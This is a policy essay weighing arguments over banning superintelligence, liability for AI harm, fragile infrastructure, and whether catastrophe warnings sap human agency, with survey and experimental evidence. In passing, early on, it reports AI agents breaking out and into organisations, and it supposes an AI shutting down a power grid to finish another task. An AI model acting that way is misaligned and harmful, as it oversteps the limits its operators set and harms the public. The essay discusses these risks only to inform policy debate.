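She worries about harm caused by an AI system that nobody is obviously directing. If such a system shuts down an energy grid because that was the easiest way to finish some other task, it may be unclear who should end up in court or pay the victims. The law of England and Wales already covers some cases. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a taskforce on the subject found that employers could be liable for harm from their employees' use of AI, and professionals for failing to use reasonable care and skill. Product makers might be liable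 even if they were not at fault. Laura Gallagher, a lawyer at the firm, expects liability to stay with the people and organisations that design, deploy and use AI.

That list is longer than Harkness's "users", and it needs to be, because developers and government testers set the agents in motion in the summer's incidents, with no customers involved. The British government, like Harkness, prefers to regulate AI where people use it. The ministerial reply in the exchange between Goldsmith and Wood (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, commits Britain to having existing regulators oversee most AI systems "at the point of use". Such rules work well for software that takes notes in a doctor's surgery, but they could easily miss an agent that breaks out before it goes on sale.

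Liability also applies only after the damage is done. The prospect of paying compensation gives a company a reason to be careful, but no extra reason once the damages would be enough to bankrupt it. It gives no reason at all if nobody survives to claim. ControlAI argued in The Spectator Australia's *We are closer to AI extinction than we think* (2026) that after a catastrophe "There won't even be anyone left to blame." Harkness can reply that such a catastrophe is unlikely, but her case for accountability then depends on her case that humanity will survive.

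### Power cuts and closed airports

Harkness gives three examples of fragile infrastructure failing without a superintelligence: a fire that closed Heathrow, a blackout in Spain and Portugal, and a brief failure of British air traffic control in the week she was writing.

The Heathrow fire fits her argument well. It started at an electricity substation and shut the airport for most of 21 March 2025. In July, the National Energy System Operator, which runs Britain's grid, reported that moisture had most likely got into part of a transformer. Tests had shown raised moisture in 2018, and nobody had dealt with it properly. Heathrow had two other supply points, but its internal network was set up so that losing one of the three knocked out critical systems.

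She is less accurate about the blackout, which she says lasted "for days on end". The power failed at 12:33, Spanish time, on 28 April 2025. Operators had restored the transmission grid shortly after midnight in Portugal and at about four in the morning in Spain, roughly 16 hours after the failure, according to the factual report published that October by ENTSO-E, the European association of grid operators. Harkness blames unusual fluctuations of supply and demand, but the report describes voltage rising out of control and generators disconnecting one after another. Her point still holds, because a blackout of that length across two countries is a serious failure.

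The air traffic control failure was too recent for an official report. A much bigger one in August 2023 disrupted the journeys of more than 700,000 passengers, and an independent review for the Civil Aviation Authority traced it to a single flight plan that included two places with the same code. The main computer system could not process the plan and shut down, and the backup then received the same plan and shut down too.

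Harkness concludes from cases like these that if a simple maintenance failure can close one of the world's busiest airports, "a future superintelligent machine is the least of our worries". But weak infrastructure is also a reason to worry more about a capable attacker. Engineers plan for accidents, which usually happen in one place, by adding spare parts and backups, but an attacker can pick the worst moment, hit several places at once and disable the backups first. Harkness partly recognizes this, because a few lines earlier she asks what a superintelligent AI could do to such fragile systems.

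The summer's incidents also show the limits of defence. Narayan told Parliament that existing best practice for controlling AI agents, along with comprehensive monitoring, would almost certainly have prevented them. But those precautions were mostly for the people running the agents to take. The agents broke into organisations that had all met the cybersecurity standards in their jurisdictions.

The government is nonetheless doing much of what Harkness asks. Narayan listed a bill to require health, energy and transport services to manage cyber threats, £210 million for the security of public services and £90 million for resilience in the wider economy. The list also included £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biological threats and the other on responding to incidents involving AI agents.

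### Whether a ban could work

Supporters of a ban start from the claim that nobody knows how to keep a superintelligence under control. The AI Security Institute gave them some support when it told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations", as The Straits Times reported, and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. Browne contrasts this with the first nuclear test in 1945. Some of the scientists had feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely, but no one has done a similar calculation for superintelligence.

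ControlAI also compares AI to Covid in February 2020, when most countries still had few cases and what mattered was how quickly the number was doubling. The group says the length of task AI can complete on its own is also doubling every few months, so a government that waits for obvious danger will act too late. The comparison is a good reason to prepare early, but it doesn't show where the growth will lead. Epidemics eventually slow down, and being able to complete longer tasks is not the same as having the power to overthrow a government.

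The idea of a ban has wide support. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 call for a prohibition drew support from Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry and the Trump ally Steve Bannon. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*, reported the institute's own poll, in which 64 per cent of American adults agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is provably safe and controllable, and only 5 per cent supported the unregulated status quo. Tegmark restated this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which counts everyone who was unsure as an opponent.

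A British ban would not stop superintelligence by itself. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* applies only where a substantial part of the work takes place in the UK, while Anthropic and OpenAI are American companies racing each other and Chinese rivals. The bill therefore presents the law as a first step towards an international agreement. Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Sobel wants AI safety to be part of its programme.

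Such agreements do exist. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, a peer cited weapons treaties ratified by more than 98 per cent of the world's nations, and Mary Warnock's committee on fertility treatment, which proposed a 14-day limit on experiments with human embryos long before scientists could keep embryos alive for that long (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The embryo rule shows that lawmakers can act before a technology arrives. But neither chemical weapons nor research on two-week-old embryos was expected to be nearly as profitable as advanced AI, and governments did not think that their economies depended on them.

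Lawmakers also have to define what they are banning. In the US, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covers AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. Sobel's bill avoids this problem by defining superintelligence as a threat to the state, but then nobody can be sure that a system meets the definition until it is dangerous. The draft therefore focuses heavily on hacking skills and automated research, which inspectors can at least test for.

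Harkness discusses none of these serious difficulties. She calls prevention futile, which is odd given that she insisted in 2023 that AI's future was within our collective control. A ban could also be worth having even if it fell well short of stopping superintelligence. Delaying the most dangerous systems by five years, for example, would give engineers five more years to fix substations.

Sobel and Harkness are worried about much the same thing. When Sobel proposed an earlier measure, set out in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, he warned about coordinated cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and complained that the country was unprepared. His bill would require the government to plan how to keep infrastructure running if someone built a superintelligence anyway, and to rehearse those plans every six months. A government could pass the whole bill and also follow Harkness's advice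 about airports and power stations.

The two policies could still conflict over hacking. An AI model that can find a way into a power company's network can also help the company's engineers find and fix the weakness. The draft would require developers to withhold that ability, which might leave British defenders with weaker tools than attackers who use foreign models.

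## Whether talk of catastrophe weakens human agency or diverts attention

Harkness's case against a ban is mostly practical, but an older worry about how people see themselves underlies it and runs through her 2024 book and the end of her 2023 essay. Critics of the AI warnings often turn that worry into two objections to the warnings. The agency claim is that talk of catastrophe encourages people to feel powerless, and the diversion claim is that it draws attention away from present harms and decisions. Agency here means people's capacity to form purposes, make choices and answer for them. Harkness states neither claim outright, though readers could easily attribute both to her.

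### *Technology Is Not the Problem*

Harkness set out to write a book about how companies collect personal data and ended up writing about why people let them. Italia interviewed her about it for the magazine Quillette in *The Problem Isn't Technology, It's Us*. Harkness said that people complain about being profiled and complain again when the profile is wrong. She thinks this is because they want others to recognise them as they see themselves. In a passage that Italia read aloud, Harkness predicts that identity will be the idea that most influences Western societies over the next 30 years or so, ahead of AI.

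She thinks this has a drawback. According to her literary agency, Janklow & Nesbit UK, *Technology is Not the Problem* argues that people have come to see themselves as objects of other people's recognition and less as "subjects and authors of our own lives". Harkness gave Italia an example from her own Twitter account. Twitter's software classified her as a man, and a Cambridge University profiling tool estimated her age at about 30, because people with similar feeds tended to be men of that age. A friend wouldn't compare her with millions of strangers, and might notice that she could become good at something she has never tried.

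The loss of agency she describes is gradual and rather comfortable. Technology makes it easier for people to choose from options somebody else has set, and harder to find their own direction. She told Italia that people like social media partly because "we don't feel we have much agency in a lot of our lives", whereas they can control what they post. The danger is that they put more and more energy into social media and stop trying things in the real world that might fail.

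Extinction doesn't come up in the interview. Harkness had a chance to connect the two subjects at the 2024 Hay Festival event "AI: Nothing to Fear?", which the festival advertised with talk of a "looming apocalypse" and a possible golden age. But the advertisement doesn't show what she said there.

### How far Harkness makes either claim

At the end of the 2023 essay, Harkness wishes that our machines could make us more hopeful and give us "some belief in our own capacity to steer" towards a better future. She evidently thinks we have too little of this belief, and the book explains why more fully. In both, she contrasts people who start things with people an outsider can explain from their behaviour. The link between the book and the essay is an inference, though an easy one.

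In Harkness's essay, people's fear of AI follows from their low opinion of themselves. The AI they imagine is a mirror in which they see themselves as "mere language machines". The claim that talk of catastrophe weakens human agency also requires that this fear makes people more passive, which Harkness never says. She may well believe it, since her closing wish makes most sense if the headlines were discouraging people, but that is an interpretation of her text.

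In 2023 she comes no closer to claiming that talk of catastrophe diverts attention from present harms. When she complains about the taste for Armageddon, she lists short-term priorities among the things that existential threats sweep aside, but she doesn't name a present harm that anyone neglected as a result. In her 2026 UnHerd column she calls a future superintelligent machine "the least of our worries" and wants governments to protect infrastructure instead of trying to prevent one. She is ranking priorities there, and a diversion claim would also have to say that campaigners caused the neglect of infrastructure. Her best example wouldn't support that, because tests found moisture in the transformer near Heathrow in 2018, five years before the extinction statement.

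### Stronger versions by other writers

In *The problem with AI apocalypticism*, published in the same week as Harkness's essay, the technology writer Norman Lewis makes the agency claim in full. He says the people warning of extinction are extreme technological determinists, who believe that technology alone decides how society develops. In his view, people adopt technologies and adapt them to their needs, and the gloom comes from an elite that thinks of machines as agents and humans as passive objects. Like Harkness, he connects this with behaviourism, and he quotes the philosopher Hannah Arendt's fear that behaviourist theories "could become true" as bureaucracies learned to manage people. He also thinks the pessimism leads to "a self-fulfilling tragedy", because frightened experts and politicians will restrict a technology that could help society move beyond its present limits.

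But Lewis treats fear of what a machine might do as if it were a belief that people can do nothing about it. An engineer who warns that a bridge will collapse isn't a fatalist, particularly if she wants the bridge closed. The signatories of the pause letter were also calling for action, in their case a pause in AI development.

*Moral Outsourcing from Humans to Machines* (Malik, 2023) opens with the case of Randal Quran Reid, whom police in Georgia arrested in November 2022 for thefts in New Orleans, a city he had never visited. He spent six days in jail. The warrants cited "a credible source", which turned out to be a false match by facial recognition software. Malik blames the people who built the software, the people who deployed it, and the police who trusted the match and disguised it in the paperwork. Blaming the machine would be "moral outsourcing", the social scientist Rumman Chowdhury's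 term for holding machines responsible for human decisions.

Malik says outright that "fantasy fears" help to hide problems like Reid's, and that fear of dystopia is itself making humans more marginal and machines more central. His point about blame is close to what Harkness wrote in 2026, that responsibility lies with the humans who set AI in motion. Reid's case strongly supports that point, but it is weaker evidence of diversion because Reid went to jail months before either public warning.

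Lazar and colleagues focus more on power than on attitudes. They argue that the greatest risks come from people who control a technology and use it to accumulate wealth and power, and that the rules industry leaders wanted against rogue AI would strengthen those leaders. They compare the leaders to Prometheans who hope to profit from fire and also be trusted as the firefighters. On this account, most people are right to feel that they have little say, and the remedy is to give them more. They would begin by asking whether there is a democratic majority anywhere "for creating such systems at all", a question Harkness doesn't raise.

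### Testing the diversion claim

The claim that talk of catastrophe diverts attention was widespread in the summer of 2023. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) quotes and disputes a *Nature* editorial from that summer, which urged people to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Few people who made the claim explained how the diversion would work. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks it into steps. In one version, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. Both causal links must hold for this version to be true. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money, and the rush to build more systems then made people worry about extinction.

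Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of catastrophe diverts people's attention from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Some participants saw five headlines, each with an opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw five about immediate dangers or five about benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they differed in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

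The existential headlines raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted because Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses at once. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

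| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| Capability | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

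Six of the seven changes are in the opposite direction to what the diversion claim predicts. The exception is a fall in perceived impact in May, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It would have supported the critics if it had lasted, but it disappeared in June, when the sample was larger. Every group in the June experiment also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

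This is good evidence against the simplest form of the claim, that a person who reads about extinction stops caring about bias or lost jobs. Hoes was careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. But a parliament has limited time to debate bills, so one danger could still take attention from another even when people are highly concerned about both. The participants also read only a handful of headlines, in 2024. By September 2026, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), people outside the laboratories were increasingly hearing the warnings as a safety alarm about a real product.

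Hoes and Gilardi also did not study legislators, funders or editors, who decide where money and airtime go. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* treats those questions as open. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can obscure documented harms.

The limited evidence about institutions is mixed. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. One was about the future of journalism and another about election deepfakes, so present harms were still on the agenda. But the 21 witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and Leach describes how participants made other approaches to regulation look infeasible or even anti-American. That is closer to Lazar and colleagues' worry about power than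 to the worry that talk of catastrophe diverts attention.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as extreme risks. But at the British summit a few days later, three of the four roundtables on risk concerned extreme dangers. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million, more than double its previous grant. These examples don't show what would have happened without the warnings, and the diversion claim depends on that.

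Concern about AI's present harms can also increase support for drastic remedies. In experiments described in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), people who learned about deceptive uses of AI in elections became more likely to support a complete stop to AI development. If worries about present harms and catastrophe reinforce each other, critics who publicise deepfakes may be building support for the campaigners they consider a distraction.

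### Whether fear makes people act

The agency claim is harder to test because nobody has run an experiment that tells people AI may kill them and tracks what they do for a year. But psychologists have spent decades studying how people respond to frightening messages about smoking and disease. According to the extended parallel process model, summarised in *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* (2026), people respond to a frightening message by dealing with the danger if they believe that a remedy works and that they can carry it out. Otherwise, they deal with their fear by avoiding the subject or playing it down.

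A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many experiments, broadly supports the model. *Reactions to threatening health messages* reports its finding that threats worked only when people felt able to act. When they didn't, the effect was negative, though just short of statistical significance. A more comprehensive meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues concluded that fear appeals work. *Going with the Grain of Cognition* cites this second meta-analysis but warns that fear appeals may backfire on people who feel unable to follow the advice.

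Climate change is a closer comparison, since one person can do little about it alone. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* describes a test of 11 kinds of message and exercise on 59,440 people in 63 countries. "Doom and gloom" messages increased people's willingness to share information on social media the most. But none of the 11 increased the effort people put into having trees planted, and about half reduced it. A later study, *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation* (2025), found some evidence that gloomy messages do increase people's motivation to make an effort. *Fear motivates and dread stalls* (2026) reports that people in Britain who felt afraid were more supportive of climate policy, while people who felt dread were not. The study couldn't establish whether the fear caused the support.

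Frightening people doesn't generally make them passive, but their response depends a lot on whether they can see something to do. The extinction statement was badly designed in this respect, because it alarmed the public without telling them what to do. The pause letter and Sobel's bill at least give people something to demand from a government. By the same reasoning, telling frightened people that prevention is futile would be likely to make them give up. Harkness partly avoids this by saying governments should protect infrastructure instead.

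Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27 per cent of 3,008 registered American voters thought AI likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent named AI among their two top issues. A quarter of those polled thought extinction likely and ranked other issues higher. Perhaps they had resigned themselves to it, but they may equally have been giving a casual answer to a strange question while worrying more about rent and hospital bills.

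Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, looked for messages that would get people to sign a petition or contact a politician. They showed 1,063 Americans four messages at a time from a set of 18 and asked which were the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and existential risk came last. The method only ranks messages against one another, so the weakest may still have persuaded some people. The researchers also want to mobilise the public themselves. In their earlier survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, respondents saw technological change as something that happens to them. This is very similar to the condition Harkness describes in her book, but the researchers connect it with distrust of AI companies and a wider sense of grievance, and don't blame warnings of extinction.

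People who choose to hear the worst case can come away wanting action. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that after a discussion of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard in March 2026, 96 per cent of 89 attendees agreed that reducing the risk should be a priority. Their median estimate of the risk was 70 per cent, yet they hadn't concluded that nothing could be done. But people who spend an evening on such a book are hardly typical, and agreeing committed them to nothing.

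### Who the fatalists are

Technological fatalism is the belief that technology develops and takes effect regardless of what people decide. In *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), Oldenburg and Papyshev looked for beliefs of this kind in three manifestos. One was by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to wipe out humanity unless governments intervene. The others were by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants technology to accelerate, and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies harm to marginalised communities.

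Oldenburg and Papyshev found determinism in all three texts. MIRI's authors expected catastrophe, Andreessen expected markets to bring prosperity, and DAIR's researchers expected AI to entrench inequality. This suggests that fatalism is not limited to people who worry about extinction. However, Oldenburg and Papyshev examined only one text from each camp, and they don't claim to show how such ideas reach policymakers.

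Their use of "fatalistic" is also questionable. They apply it to MIRI's text while acknowledging that MIRI calls for worldwide cooperation and an "off switch" for AI development. Fatalism is the belief that something will happen whatever people do, but MIRI warns that something terrible will happen unless people act. The same defence applies to DAIR, whose researchers insist that people can refuse to build harmful systems.

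The journalist Garrison Lovely makes this reply to the agency claim most directly in the Guardian article *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (2025). Lovely argues that the real fatalists are among the people building AI. Sam Altman told the New York Times in 2019 that "Technology happens because it is possible", and the manifesto of effective accelerationism, a pro-technology movement, says that its engine "cannot be stopped". Lovely answers that people make technology happen and have often decided not to. Biologists halted recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s until they had rules for them. Nobody has cloned a human being, and most of the world's roughly three dozen nuclear weapons programmes ended without a bomb.

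Lovely argues that it matters a great deal whether human-level AI takes five years or a hundred to arrive, and that people can influence which, though he doesn't claim it will never arrive. He has since expanded the argument into a book, *Obsolete*, whose subtitle ends "and How to Stop It", according to Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026). The essay Keep the Future Human, which argues for hard global limits on AI, similarly calls inevitability "a choice masquerading as fate".

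If that is right, campaigning for a pause or a ban takes a great deal of human agency. People have to agree on a goal, persuade governments and give up something valuable. The goal may be mistaken, but people who thought humans were powerless would not bother to campaign for it.

### Whether "futile" concedes the point

This is a problem for Harkness, who calls it "futile" to try to prevent increasingly autonomous AI and doesn't say why. She may mean that such AI is coming whatever anyone decides, which is the kind of fatalism Lovely attacks. Or she may mean that this bill, in this country, wouldn't stop companies elsewhere. That would be a judgement about who has the power to decide, and she could hold it without thinking that technology has a will of its own.

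The second reading is more charitable and fits better with the rest of the column. People can doubt a particular ban and still hold others responsible for what they do with AI, just as they can think alcohol prohibition fails and still want drunk drivers prosecuted. Lovely asks why anyone who thinks human-level AI is inevitable would bother to persuade others of it. Harkness's reason is that she wants governments to spend their effort on power stations.

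There is still some tension between "futile" and Harkness's emphasis on responsibility. We usually blame people only for things they could have avoided. If developers are responsible for setting a dangerous system in motion, they could have chosen not to, so its arrival wasn't inevitable. Harkness can reply that such a system may be inevitable even if each developer could choose not to build it. A large town can expect some burglaries even though every burglar could have chosen not to steal. She could therefore blame any company that builds a dangerous machine and still expect that one will.

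That makes her position consistent, but she rejects only part of technological fatalism. She firmly denies that AI will affect society in the same way whatever people decide, but she comes close to accepting that it will be developed whatever they decide. In 2023 she wanted people to believe they could steer towards a future they had chosen, but by 2026 she was mainly asking them to prepare for one that somebody else would build.
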